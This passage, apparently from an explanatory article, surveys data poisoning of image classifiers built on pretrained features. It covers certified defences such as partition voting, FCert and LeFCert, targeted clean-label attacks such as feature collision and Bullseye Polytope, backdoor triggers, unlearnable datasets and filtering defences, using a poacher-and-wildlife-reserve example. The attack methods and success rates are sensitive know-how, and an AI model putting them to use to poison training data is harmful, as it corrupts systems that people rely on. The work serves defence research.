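The conjecture may also overstate the threat from indiscriminate attacks. It applies to one input at a time, and Suya and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants to spoil the whole classifier must use the same poison against every input. They also note that attacks that add examples can be much weaker than attacks that alter existing ones.

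### Taking a vote

The defence in these experiments was Deep Partition Aggregation, an earlier method by Levine and Feizi. It provides a certificate, a proof that a prediction will stay the same under any attack within a stated budget. It works in four steps:

1. A fixed formula, called a hash function, assigns every training example to one of *k* groups according to its content.
2. A separate classifier trains on each group, using a procedure that always gives the same result for the same data.
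3. Every classifier votes on the new input, and the class with the most votes wins.
4. The lead over the runner-up determines how much poison the prediction can withstand.

Because the groups don't overlap, one inserted or removed example can affect only one classifier. In the worst case, that classifier switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The prediction is therefore safe if the number of changes is at most half the lead, with a small adjustment for ties.

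Suppose the reserve trains 250 classifiers, and 181 of them label a picture "fox", 40 label it "deer" and the remaining 29 choose other animals. After 70 insertions or removals, "fox" would still have at least 111 votes and "deer" at most 110. One more change could give "deer" the lead, so the certificate covers 70 insertions or removals. It holds for any planted pictures, with any labels, and would cover the 50 that the attacker planted in the first section. Altering an existing picture counts as one removal and one insertion, so the same certificate covers 35 altered pictures.

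The drawback is that each classifier sees little data. With 50,000 pictures and 250 groups, each would learn to recognise ten animals from about 200 pictures. Good pretrained features would probably help most here, since a linear head can learn from far fewer pictures than a whole network. If these features let the reserve use more groups without losing accuracy, the certificates would cover more poison.

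Wang and Feizi (2023) measured this loss of accuracy in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, using a version of ImageNet with 1.28 million training pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. A single network got 52.5% of the test pictures right. Voting reduced this to 35.9% with 3 groups, 26.0% with 7 and 18.3% with 16. With 16 groups, the reserve would lose about two thirds of its correct answers. Even a unanimous vote of the 16 classifiers could tolerate no more than 8 inserted or removed pictures in a training set of more than a million.

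The task was unusually hard, with 1,000 classes and about 80 pictures per class in each of the 16 groups. On an easier version, where a classifier could make 100 guesses, accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 83.2%.

Voting also gave some protection beyond what the certificate covers. Wang and Feizi pasted a black square onto random training pictures, changed their labels to one chosen class and measured how often the square then worked as a trigger. With 32 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded 70.3% of the time against a single network and 22.5% against a vote among 16. With 128 pictures, the rates were 95.0% and 83.5%, and with 384 they were almost the same. Wang and Feizi explain that a network may need several poisoned examples to learn the trigger. When 32 poisoned pictures are split among 16 networks, each gets only about two.

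The certificate may greatly overstate the danger because it assumes that a single poisoned example can completely control a classifier. Suya and colleagues note that an improved version of the method with 500 groups certifies no predictions on CIFAR-10 when 0.5% of the data is poisoned. Yet the best indiscriminate attack they cite needed 3% poison to lower an ordinary network's accuracy from 95% to 81%.

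### Certificates from a few pictures

Wang, Zou and Jia (2024) used frozen features directly in *FCert*, a method meant to certify few-shot classification, in which the user has only a few labelled pictures of each class. They assume an attacker who knows those pictures, the method and all the extractor's weights, and who can replace some of the pictures or their labels with anything.

FCert classifies a new picture without training a head. It measures the distance between the new picture's features and those of each labelled picture. For each class, it discards an equal number of the largest and smallest distances and averages the rest, then chooses the class with the smallest average. Discarding the extremes limits the influence of any single labelled picture.

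Suppose the reserve has five pictures of foxes, at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from a new picture. FCert discards the 1 and the 5 and averages the rest, which gives 3. An attacker who can replace one fox picture raises the average most by replacing the closest with one that is very far away. FCert then discards the attacker's picture and the 2, and the average of 3, 4 and 5 is 4. The average can't go any higher, however far away the attacker's picture is.

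Suppose the deer pictures are at distances 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, so their median is 8. An attacker who replaces the furthest picture with a very close one can lower the median to 7. Since the fox median of 4 is still less than 7, the prediction "fox" is certain to survive one replacement in each class.

This calculation shows why better features lead to stronger certificates. The attacker can shift each average only within the range of the clean distances, so the possible damage depends on how widely those distances vary, and the safety margin is the gap between the classes. These quantities are similar to the spread and separation that Suya and colleagues measured, but here discarding extreme distances automatically limits how far the attacker can shift the average. The protection ends when the attacker has replaced more of a class's pictures than FCert discards at each end. With ten pictures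 per class, FCert can discard at most four at each end.

Wang, Zou and Jia tested FCert with features from CLIP and DINOv2, and also attacked an ordinary linear probe on the same features. FCert's certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that it both classified correctly and could certify, was higher than the linear probe's accuracy under one particular attack. The frozen features alone were not enough to protect the probe.

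FCert ignores CLIP's ability to compare pictures with text. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, added this in a method called LeFCert. For each class, LeFCert calculates

*R* = (trimmed sum of *p*) + λ × (trimmed mean of *q*) × *d*,

and chooses the class with the lowest *R*. The values of *p* are the distances between the new picture and the labelled pictures of the class, as in FCert. The values of *q* are the distances between those labelled pictures and the name of the class, in a phrase such as "a photo of a fox". The distance between the new picture and that phrase is *d*, and λ sets how much the text counts. An attacker can change some values of *p* and *q*, but not the class names, so *d* remains the same.

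Lai and colleagues used CLIP to classify pictures from five classes, with ten labelled pictures per class. The table gives certified accuracy when the attacker can replace up to 1, 3 or 5 of the 50 labelled pictures.

| Dataset and method | No poison | 1 poisoned | 3 poisoned | 5 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS (small photographs), partition voting | 88% | 86% | 60% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS, FCert | 88% | 84% | 72% | 0% |
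| CIFAR-FS, LeFCert | 98% | 98% | 96% | 0% |
| Tiered-ImageNet, partition voting | 88% | 82% | 66% | 0% |
| Tiered-ImageNet, FCert | 92% | 88% | 70% | 0% |
| Tiered-ImageNet, LeFCert | 98% | 96% | 92% | 0% |
| CUB200-2011 (bird species), partition voting | 94% | 92% | 66% | 0% |
| CUB200-2011, FCert | 96% | 88% | 66% | 0% |
| CUB200-2011, LeFCert | 96% | 94% | 84% | 0% |

Three poisoned pictures out of 50 is 6% of the data, a far larger share than partition voting could protect against on ImageNet. But the guarantees no longer hold at five, because an attacker who puts all five into one class controls half of its pictures. The figures are also rough, since each comes from 50 test pictures and a single picture changes the result by 2 points. In a test with 500 pictures from CIFAR-FS and four poisoned pictures, certified accuracy was 37% for FCert and 90% for LeFCert, so the advantage of using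 text is unlikely to be due to chance.

Lai and colleagues compared LeFCert only with methods that do not use the class names. CLIP working from the names alone, as in the previous section, would be a harder comparison, because its certified accuracy would equal its ordinary accuracy however many pictures were poisoned. LeFCert is worth using only where the labelled pictures raise certified accuracy above that level.

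To go beyond four poisoned pictures, Lai and colleagues limited how much the attacker could change each one. Their method averages the features of many noisy copies of a picture, so a small change to the picture causes only a small change in the features. With an added step to remove the noise, it certified 62% of predictions on Tiered-ImageNet with five poisoned pictures and 48% with seven. On CIFAR-FS, it certified only 24% and 6%.

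The certified limit on each alteration was 0.1, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 32 × 32 picture by 8/255, the usual allowance for unlearnable examples, gives a size of about 1.7. An attacker could therefore go well past the certified limit with changes that are still hard to see. Certification was also slow, taking about an hour for ten rounds of five test pictures on Tiered-ImageNet, compared with less than six seconds for the basic version of LeFCert.

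### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which developers use to stop a model from revealing individual training examples, offers another kind of guarantee. A training method with privacy parameter α includes enough randomness that adding or removing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^α, so *m* such changes can multiply it by at most e^(*m*α).

If training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a classifier that labels the poacher's dog "fox", then with α = 0.1, ten planted pictures can raise this chance to at most 2.7%. With 47 or more, the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Practical methods often use a looser definition, with a small extra term that also grows with *m*. The guarantee doesn't depend on good features, but the randomness usually makes the model less accurate. Good features may recover some of that accuracy.

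### The pretrained model has to be clean

All these guarantees apply to the downstream data and take the features as given. Wang, Zou and Jia explicitly assume that a trusted organisation trained the foundation model and that nobody has tampered with its weights. The proof for LeFCert compares clean and poisoned pictures that pass through the same encoder, so it doesn't cover an attack on the encoder. Differential privacy in the final stage of training doesn't cover the pretraining data either. Partition voting would lose its main advantage if all 250 classifiers used the same compromised extractor, because one fault could then change every vote.

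A certificate also guarantees only that the poisoned downstream data did not change the answer, which may already have been wrong. If a backdoor made the extractor produce deer features for every animal with a yellow tag, FCert could certify the label "deer" for a tagged fox.

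## Can an attacker exploit frozen pretrained features?

An ordinary linear probe has no certificate, and an attacker who has a copy of its extractor can target a single picture. The attacker slightly changes the pixels of a fox picture. A person still sees a fox, but the extractor gives the picture almost the same features as a different one, such as the photograph of the poacher's dog. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues called this a feature collision in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018).

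### How one picture can tilt the boundary

Suppose the extractor gives each picture only two features, *x* and *y*. Nearly all foxes lie within 2 units of the point (0, 0) and nearly all dogs within 2 units of (10, 0). A linear probe trained on clean pictures might compute the score 5 − *x* and label a picture "fox" when the score is positive. The poacher's dog looks unusual for a dog and lies at (7, 3.8). Its score is −2, so the probe correctly labels it "dog".

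The poacher now plants an altered fox picture whose features are (7, 4). The staff label it "fox" because it shows a fox. The old boundary classifies it as a dog, and training can correct this error by tilting the boundary. The new score might be 5 − *x* + 0.6*y*.

| Picture | Features | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical fox | (0, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Typical dog | (10, 0) | −5 | −5 |
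| Planted fox | (7, 4) | −2 | 0.4 |
| Poacher's dog | (7, 3.8) | −2 | 0.28 |

The poacher's dog is now on the fox side of the boundary, along with the planted fox. Every fox and dog within 2 units of its usual place is still classified correctly, so an accuracy test would not reveal the change. The photograph of the poacher's dog is not in the training set, so its correct label has no effect on where the boundary falls. Real extractors produce hundreds or thousands of features, so the boundary can tilt in many more directions.

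If the extractor is public and frozen, the poacher can make sure that the altered fox has features (7, 4), and the staff's training can't change them while the extractor stays frozen. Full fine-tuning can change the extractor, and if the planted fox gets fox features again, it should no longer tilt the boundary.

### One poisoned picture

Shafahi and colleagues tested the frozen case on InceptionV3, a network trained on ImageNet. They trained a new final layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each and one poisoned picture. They repeated this 1,099 times, with a different test picture as the target each time, and the attack worked every time. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 points from 99.5%. The attack also worked every time when they limited the change in each colour value to 2 steps out of 255. On average, the poisoned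 picture turned the boundary by 23 degrees, compared with 31 degrees in the example above.

The conditions favoured the attacker, and Shafahi and colleagues warn that a perfect success rate is not generally possible. The final layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 pictures, so it could fit all of them, including the poisoned one. With many more pictures, or a strong penalty on large weights like the one that helped linear probes cope with wrong labels, the layer might have misclassified the poisoned picture and classified the target correctly. They did not test this. The dogs and fish also came from ImageNet, the collection from which InceptionV3 had learned its features.

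A single poisoned picture failed when Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned every weight in a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10. The early layers changed until the poisoned picture had the features of its own class again, while the decision boundary hardly moved. They explain that the poison relies on flaws in those layers, which further training on the poisoned picture repairs.

To attack a network whose layers were all fine-tuned, the researchers used about 50 poisoned pictures made from varied originals, each with a faint overlay of the target. This made it hard for training to separate the target from all of them. The decision boundary still did not move, but the target's features moved in among those of the wrong class. About 60% of attempts to have a bird labelled "dog" succeeded. For aeroplanes to be labelled "frog", the success rate was 53% for random targets and 70% for the 50 that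 the network had classified with the least confidence. Fine-tuning every layer therefore increased the number of poisoned pictures from one to dozens and made the attack less reliable, but did not prevent it.

### Surrounding the target

A collision in one network may miss in another, because each network arranges its features differently. Bullseye Polytope, the attack that Aghakhani and colleagues developed, allows for this by using several poisoned pictures whose features average out to those of the target. It relies on a property of linear classifiers. For poisoned pictures with features *p*₁ to *p*ₖ,

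*w* · (average of the *p*ⱼ) + *b* = average of the scores *w* · *p*ⱼ + *b*.

If the probe gives every poisoned picture a positive score for "fox", the average of their features must also get a positive score. The features of the target, a picture of a dog, lie at that average, so the dog scores positive for "fox" too. An earlier attack, Convex Polytope, only required the target to be somewhere among the poisoned pictures, and it often ended up near the edge. Putting the target in the middle leaves some room for error if the reserve's extractor differs from the one the attacker used.

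Aghakhani and colleagues tested this on frozen feature extractors trained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. They trained a linear head on 500 other pictures, five of them poisoned. The attacker didn't have the extractors' weights, but trained 18 substitute networks on the same 48,000 pictures. The attacker could change each colour value by up to about 25 out of 255, roughly three times the usual limit. With five poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded 42.5% of the time, averaged over eight networks. The success rate rose to 57.8% with ten poisoned pictures and 75% with 25.

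When the attack failed, it was usually because the training set contained clean pictures of the target's class with features close to the target's. In the two-dimensional example, a few clean pictures of dogs near (7, 3.8) would keep the boundary in place. A reserve with many varied pictures of dogs should therefore be harder to attack than one with only a few similar pictures, and an attacker who can choose the target would choose an odd-looking dog.

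The attacks' success depended heavily on access to the pretraining data. When the substitute and real extractors were trained on different CIFAR-10 images, only 20–25% of attacks succeeded. This lower rate offers little reassurance to anyone who freezes a public model, because the attacker can use that model directly instead of substitutes.

The simpler form of Convex Polytope, which arranged the poison around the target only in the last layer, succeeded less than 5% of the time against full fine-tuning. Arranging the poison in several layers at once made the attack work again. Under full fine-tuning, the strongest version of Bullseye Polytope beat Convex Polytope by an average of 26.75 points. In a separate test with photographs of cars as targets, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 51% of the time despite full fine-tuning. The learning rate in these fine-tuning experiments was a thousandth of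 the one for the linear heads, so the features may not have changed much. The protection from fine-tuning probably depends on how far it moves the weights.

An attacker may also be unable to predict the exact image the model will see, as when a poacher plans for one photograph and the trail camera takes a different one. Schwarzschild and colleagues simulated this by flipping the target image left to right. The success rate fell from 92% to 7% for Feature Collision and from 88% to 40% for Convex Polytope. Aghakhani and colleagues partly solved the problem by designing the poison from five photographs of the same car at different angles. With a frozen extractor, the attack then worked on about half of the angles not used to design the poison, over 16 percentage points more than with one photograph.

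### Frozen features or training from scratch?

These experiments used different networks, datasets and limits on the attacker, so their success rates are hard to compare. Schwarzschild and colleagues built their benchmark to test the attacks under the same conditions. They limited every pixel change to 8 steps out of 255 and chose the targets at random.

The frozen extractor was pretrained on different classes from those in the poisoned data. The attacker had either the exact extractor ("known" below) or only an extractor of a different design ("unknown"). The table gives attack success rates, as percentages, on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

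| Attack | CIFAR-10, frozen, known | CIFAR-10, frozen, unknown | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, frozen, known | TinyImageNet, frozen, unknown | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26 | not tested | not tested | 32 |
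| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the attacker has the feature extractor, freezing it looks like a mistake. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time on CIFAR-10, while the best attack on networks trained from scratch, Witches' Brew, succeeded 26% of the time. Witches' Brew doesn't depend on fixed features, because its poisoned pictures change the weights in the direction that would mislabel the target. The 26% is an average that includes 45% on a ResNet-18, the type of network the attacker had used to design the poison, and 8% on a VGG11.

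If the attacker doesn't have the extractor, the ranking changes. No attack on an unknown frozen extractor succeeded more than 10.5% of the time. Using the same architecture helped little when the weights differed. When Aghakhani and colleagues tested the benchmark's poisoned images on another ResNet-18 with different weights, Bullseye Polytope's success rate dropped from 85% to 10%.

Keeping its choice of extractor secret would help the reserve, but an attacker can design poison against several likely extractors at once. When Schwarzschild and colleagues tried this with feature collision, success against unknown extractors rose to 19.5% with 50 poisoned pictures, 33% with 100 and 69% with 250. Few attackers could manage 250 poisoned pictures, which is as many pictures as the training set has for a whole class.

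Pretraining is far from the only difference between the two arms on CIFAR-10:

- The frozen arm had 25 poisoned pictures among 2,500, and the arm trained from scratch had 500 among 50,000. The share was 1% in both.
- Training lasted 40 epochs in one and 200 in the other.
- The attacker could know the final features in the frozen arm, but could only guess at them in the other.
- Feature collision and both Polytope attacks were designed for pretrained networks. Witches' Brew was designed for training from scratch, and nobody ran it on the frozen extractors.

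The classifiers also differed in ordinary accuracy. A ResNet-18 got about 80% of test pictures right with the frozen extractor and 95% when trained from scratch on the full set. If errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, a random target would get the attacker's label without any attack about 2% of the time with the frozen extractor and 0.6% of the time with training from scratch. This difference may fully explain some of the smallest differences in the table.

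On TinyImageNet, the attacker had 250 poisoned images in both arms, but the network trained from scratch had twice as many classes to learn. The from-scratch arm also had only 25 trials, so the 44% for Bullseye Polytope could easily be off by 10 points. The benchmark is good evidence that a known, frozen extractor is dangerous, but it can't show how much of the danger comes from pretraining, because the two kinds of classifier weren't trained on the same images and poison.

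The low figures for the two backdoors, both clean-label attacks, also need some care. In settings close to their original ones, the clean-label backdoor worked 86% of the time and the hidden-trigger backdoor 69%. Halving the permitted alteration, from 16 steps to 8, reduced the clean-label backdoor's success rate from 86% to 10%. A poacher who posts pictures of tagged animals labelled "deer" is under no such limit, and the benchmark did not test that attack.

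### The same share of poison in a larger dataset

Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the size of the training set while keeping the poisoned share at 1%. For the table below, they ran each attack in its original setting, so the rows differ in network and training method.

| Attack (training method) | 5 of 500 | 25 of 2,500 | 100 of 10,000 | 500 of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (full fine-tuning) | 46% | 67% | 72% | 78% |
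| Convex Polytope (linear head) | 100% | 98% | 82% | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor (from scratch) | 6% | 2% | 4% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor (linear head) | 26% | 43% | 55% | 53% |

A larger dataset with the same share of poison made Convex Polytope much weaker and feature collision stronger. The clean-label backdoor hardly worked until it had hundreds of examples. In the benchmark's own frozen setting, success rates didn't rise or fall steadily with dataset size. Feature collision succeeded 2% of the time with 500 pictures, 22% with 2,500 and 18% with 50,000. Convex Polytope succeeded 19%, 33% and 4% of the time at the same sizes. So the reserve can't work out its risk from the poisoned share alone, and whether collecting more pictures helps depends on the attack.

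### When the extractor has already seen the data

Several of the original experiments reused the pretraining images as downstream data, which should favour the attacker. An extractor already trained on the clean images makes few errors on them, so little is left to learn except the poison. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 with extractors pretrained on CIFAR-100, and three of the four attacks became less successful. They concluded that transfer learning between separate datasets may be less vulnerable than the original papers suggested.

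Their other results make this less certain. The test used ResNet-18 networks, but two of the attacks had originally used a different type. The middle column below shows the effect of changing only the network type.

| Attack | Original setting | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 4% | 16% |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 88% | 100% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 80% | 2% |
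| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 18% | 25% |

For feature collision and the hidden-trigger backdoor, the change of network alone explains the fall. Three of the attacks did slightly better on separate datasets than in the middle column. Only the clean-label backdoor did much worse, but its test also replaced training from scratch with transfer learning. Overlap may still help attackers, but this comparison doesn't establish that.

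### Lowering accuracy in general

An attacker who wants to lower a classifier's overall accuracy has a harder task than one who wants a single image misclassified. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker knows the training data, the training method and the frozen extractor. It tests a linear head trained on CIFAR-10 using features from a ResNet-50 that was pretrained on ImageNet without labels, with 1,500 poisoned images added to the 50,000 clean ones.

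The strongest attack tested first works out which features would mislead the classifier head, then looks for images that have those features but still resemble normal ones. Accuracy was 93.03% without poisoning. It fell by 21.53 percentage points when the poisoned images had to stay fairly close to the originals, and by 33.45 points when they could differ more.

Most of this damage came from a minority of the pictures. In the first case, 181 of the 1,500 contained values outside the normal range, which an ordinary image file could not store. Removing them reduced the loss to 7.21 points. In the second case, removing 274 pictures reduced the loss to 6.65 points. A simple check prevented two thirds to four fifths of the damage, although a loss of 7 points from 3% poison is still serious.

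The attacker's difficulty is turning features back into pictures. When Lu and colleagues let the attacker insert poisoned features directly, accuracy fell by 43 points. When an earlier attack had to produce normal-looking pictures, it fell by only 4.4 points. The extractor thus seems to offer some protection against indiscriminate poisoning, because there may be no normal-looking picture with the features that would do the most harm. A targeted attack faces less of this obstacle, because it tries to match the features of a specific target image, and at least that one real picture has them.

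Lu and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-18 pretrained on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. The same attacks lowered its accuracy by 6.30 and 12.44 points, compared with 21.53 and 33.45 for the ImageNet extractor. The researchers suggest that moving to a new dataset makes the head easier to poison. Features learned from one kind of image may separate the classes of another less cleanly.

This explanation is plausible, but the two extractors also differed in design, pretraining method and number of features (512 and 2,048). Most of the gap also disappears after filtering. Under the stricter requirement, the poison for the CIFAR-10 extractor was already within the normal range, so its loss of 6.30 points is best compared with the 7.21 points that remained for the ImageNet extractor after filtering removed the abnormal pictures.

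Tests on other data and feature extractors provide better support. The table gives the loss from 3% poison after abnormal pictures are removed. MoCo v3 is a method of learning from unlabelled pictures, and a vision transformer is a newer type of network than a ResNet.

| Frozen extractor | Downstream data | Accuracy without poison | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, MoCo v3 | CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 7.2 |
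| Vision transformer, MoCo v3 | CIFAR-10 | 98.9% | 6.3 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 7.1 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v3 | CIFAR-100 | 79.9% | 6.7 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v3 | PatchCamelyon | 79.1% | 15.3 |

Accuracy fell about twice as much on PatchCamelyon's tissue images, the data least like ImageNet. This fits the idea that unfamiliar data is easier to poison, though the head also had only 5,000 clean tissue images to learn from. On CIFAR-10, the vision transformer was almost 6 points more accurate than the ResNet-50 before poisoning but lost nearly as much accuracy, so accuracy on clean pictures was again a poor guide to resistance.

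### Removing the poisoned pictures

A targeted attack shows up in the features, because the planted fox is labelled "fox" but its features lie among those of dogs. The deep k-nearest-neighbours filter compares each training picture with the *k* pictures whose features are closest, and removes the picture if its label isn't the most common one among them.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested the filter against Bullseye Polytope, with 500 training pictures and an attacker who didn't know about the defence. With five poisoned pictures, comparing each picture with its 10 nearest neighbours stopped the attack completely. The filter removed about 26 pictures, so the reserve would lose about 21 clean pictures along with the five poisoned ones. With ten poisoned pictures, the attack still succeeded 26.5% of the time at 10 neighbours, because the poisoned pictures are close to each other and have matching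 labels. Reducing the rate to 0.25% took 22 neighbours. In general, the number of neighbours, *k*, had to be about twice the number of poisoned pictures, and the staff would not know how many were poisoned.

The filter did much worse when the target belonged to none of the classes. Suppose the poacher wants a photograph of himself labelled "fox", in a collection that has no class for people. His planted foxes would then lie in an otherwise empty region, where the filter would have no correctly labelled neighbours to check them against. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this with flowers as targets, and the attack still worked 66% of the time when the filter compared each picture with 50 neighbours. Stopping the attack took more than 150 neighbours, and the filter then removed over 70 pictures, 45 of them clean.

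A cruder filter, which removes the pictures furthest from the centre of their class, was less effective. Against 25 poisoned pictures, it lowered the attack's success rate only from 75% to 70%, even after removing 40% of the training set.

Both filters use only the final features. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, proposed a filter that uses many layers of the pretrained network. For each picture, it records the mean and variance of the signals at each batch normalisation layer, a common component that rescales the signals passing through a network. These numbers form the picture's characteristic vector. The filter compares this vector with the average for each class and removes the picture if its label differs from the closest class.

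The filter is based on the idea that a poisoned fox must resemble a dog inside the network to have any effect. A poisoned picture that still looks like a fox at every layer will pass the filter, but it should also be harmless. De Gaspari and colleagues report that their method stopped more attacks than existing defences in all their experiments and left the classifier more accurate. It needs no trusted pictures, but it does need an extractor made robust by its own training. This method, too, could be weak against a target from outside all the classes, since a planted fox might move towards the poacher's photograph and still be closer to the foxes than to any other class.

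The attacker in their tests knew the training data and the extractor. An attacker who also knows about the filter could design around it. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attacker can use any measure of how abnormal a picture is to make poison that scores as normal. This is easier when the filter relies on a public extractor, because the attacker can run the filter himself before he posts anything.

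### Making the model harder to poison

Geiping and colleagues therefore change the training instead of the dataset. At each step, their method divides a small batch of training pictures into two groups. It alters the first group to make the current model mislabel the second, then trains the model on both groups with their correct labels. After many rounds, the model should have learned to classify a target correctly even when the training data contains poison designed against that target. They call this poison immunity, and report that it withstands attackers who know about it and reduces accuracy less than differential privacy does. The user has to decide in advance how large an alteration to defend against.

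Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman proposed another change to training in 2022, called friendly noise. It adds as much noise to each picture as possible without changing the network's prediction, plus some random noise, to disrupt the attacker's finely tuned alterations.

The attack's success also depends heavily on how the developer trained the extractor. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that ordinary data augmentation during pretraining, such as randomly flipping and cropping pictures, helped reduce the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 42% and of Convex Polytope from 88% to 37%. Geiping and colleagues note that training a network to resist adversarial examples also gives it some resistance to poisoning, but makes it less accurate. Both results make sense if feature collisions depend on flaws in the extractor. If slightly altering a picture of a fox barely changes its features, the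 poacher will struggle to create a collision. But if the reserve downloads an extractor and freezes it, the staff can't repair such flaws, so any resistance in the features has to come from the original developer.

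## Do pretrained models overcome data altered to be unlearnable?

The owner of an unlearnable dataset alters every picture in it, usually without knowing who will train on it, whereas the attacks on frozen features used a few pictures aimed at one target. When Huang and colleagues added their noise to all of CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch got only 16–20% of unaltered test pictures right, against 95% for one trained on the originals. This differs from memorising random wrong labels, because all the labels were correct. Stopping early didn't help, because the noise kept accuracy low throughout training.

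Huang and colleagues wanted to protect people's privacy. In one test, they altered the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a collection. A face recognition system trained on the collection identified those 50 people 16% of the time and everyone else 86% of the time.

The same study gave an early hint that good features could overcome the noise. Some face systems compare the features of two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. One such system still worked well on the 50 protected people because it had learned useful features from the pictures of the other 10,525.

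### Why the alteration is easier to learn than the picture

In *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks Are Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a linear classifier to predict each picture's label from its alteration alone. The classifier fitted every label for three of four alteration methods and 91.5% for the fourth. A linear classifier trained on the clean pictures fitted only 49.9%. So a network trained from scratch on altered pictures of foxes can predict the label "fox" from a simple pattern, called a shortcut, and training then does little to teach it what a fox looks like.

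Yu and colleagues then made patterns of flat, faint blocks that were similar within each class and unrelated to the pictures. Making them took less than three seconds, and a ResNet-18 trained on the altered data was only 13.5% accurate.

The pattern doesn't have to be easy for a linear classifier to fit, though. One type of alteration, called autoregressive perturbations, stops networks from learning, but Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) found in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* that a linear classifier could fit only 39.6% of these perturbations, compared with 53.9% of clean pictures.

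They also found that a network can learn useful features from altered data even when its predictions are poor. They froze networks trained on altered pictures and gave each a new head trained on 5,000 clean pictures. For one type of alteration, this raised accuracy to 70.0%, compared with 36.0% for a network whose extractor had random weights. For the version of Huang's noise that uses one pattern per class, accuracy reached only 34.1%.

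If the altered data works by giving a model a shortcut to learn, a pretrained feature extractor that already responds to what the images show, such as foxes, should help. Yu and colleagues proposed this defence in 2021. They reported that a linear probe on a pretrained extractor defeated the attacks of the time, provided that the pretraining data resembled the new data.

### Starting from ImageNet weights

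In 2026, Li and colleagues tested full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), altered with six existing methods. Their own method changed each colour value by at most the usual 8 steps out of 255. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on unaltered test pictures.

| Alteration | CIFAR-10, random weights | CIFAR-10, ImageNet weights | CIFAR-100, ImageNet weights | SVHN, ImageNet weights |
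|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 84.1% | 55.7% | 91.0% |
| Huang's noise | 16.4% | 61.8% | 55.5% | 37.6% |
| Transferable noise | 10.7% | 82.7% | 55.2% | 41.2% |
| Robust noise | 15.2% | 74.5% | 55.2% | 76.5% |
| Yu's blocks | 13.5% | 54.2% | 37.0% | 38.9% |
| Game-theoretic noise | 13.3% | 23.2% | 54.1% | 39.7% |
| Universal generator | 41.3% | 65.7% | 33.7% | 81.5% |

Pretraining almost completely overcame three of the methods on CIFAR-100. On SVHN it helped less against most of them, perhaps because ImageNet features are less suited to digits. The results also depend on the network. On CIFAR-10 with game-theoretic noise, a pretrained ResNet-18 reached only 23.2% accuracy, while a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 71.4%.

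The two CIFAR-10 columns probably come from different training schedules. The pretrained network scored 84.1% on clean pictures, 11 points less than Huang and colleagues' network trained from scratch, which suggests its training was gentle. The results for Huang's noise with random starting weights also match those published in 2021 to two decimal places on all four types of network, so Li and colleagues may have reused the published results.

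The schedule probably doesn't explain most of the difference, since shorter training doesn't overcome Huang's noise. Li and colleagues also replaced a pretrained network's layers with random ones, a few at a time, and its accuracy after training on altered pictures fell steadily.

Li and colleagues found that a pretrained network's weights changed about as much on pictures with Huang's noise as on clean pictures, so its resistance to the noise does not come from weights that hardly move. On the noisy pictures, its weights also changed much more than those of a network trained from scratch, which had found a shortcut and had little error left to correct. The pretrained network kept learning, and its accuracy on normal pictures rose along with its accuracy on the altered ones.

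### Early layers matter most

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, studied the effect of freezing part of the pretrained network. They froze different blocks of a ResNet-18, which has four main blocks of layers, and trained the rest on altered CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Alteration | From scratch | Last two blocks frozen | First block frozen | First two blocks frozen |
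|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 93.4% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Huang's noise | 18.5% | 43.2% | 55.5% | 64.9% |
| Robust noise | 17.3% | 24.8% | 29.4% | 45.8% |
| Autoregressive | 13.9% | 12.4% | 33.6% | 79.3% |

Freezing the first two blocks helped against every method, including two not shown here. Freezing the last two did not help against the autoregressive patterns. The table has no column for a pretrained network with every layer trainable, so we can't tell from it whether freezing the early layers is better than full fine-tuning.

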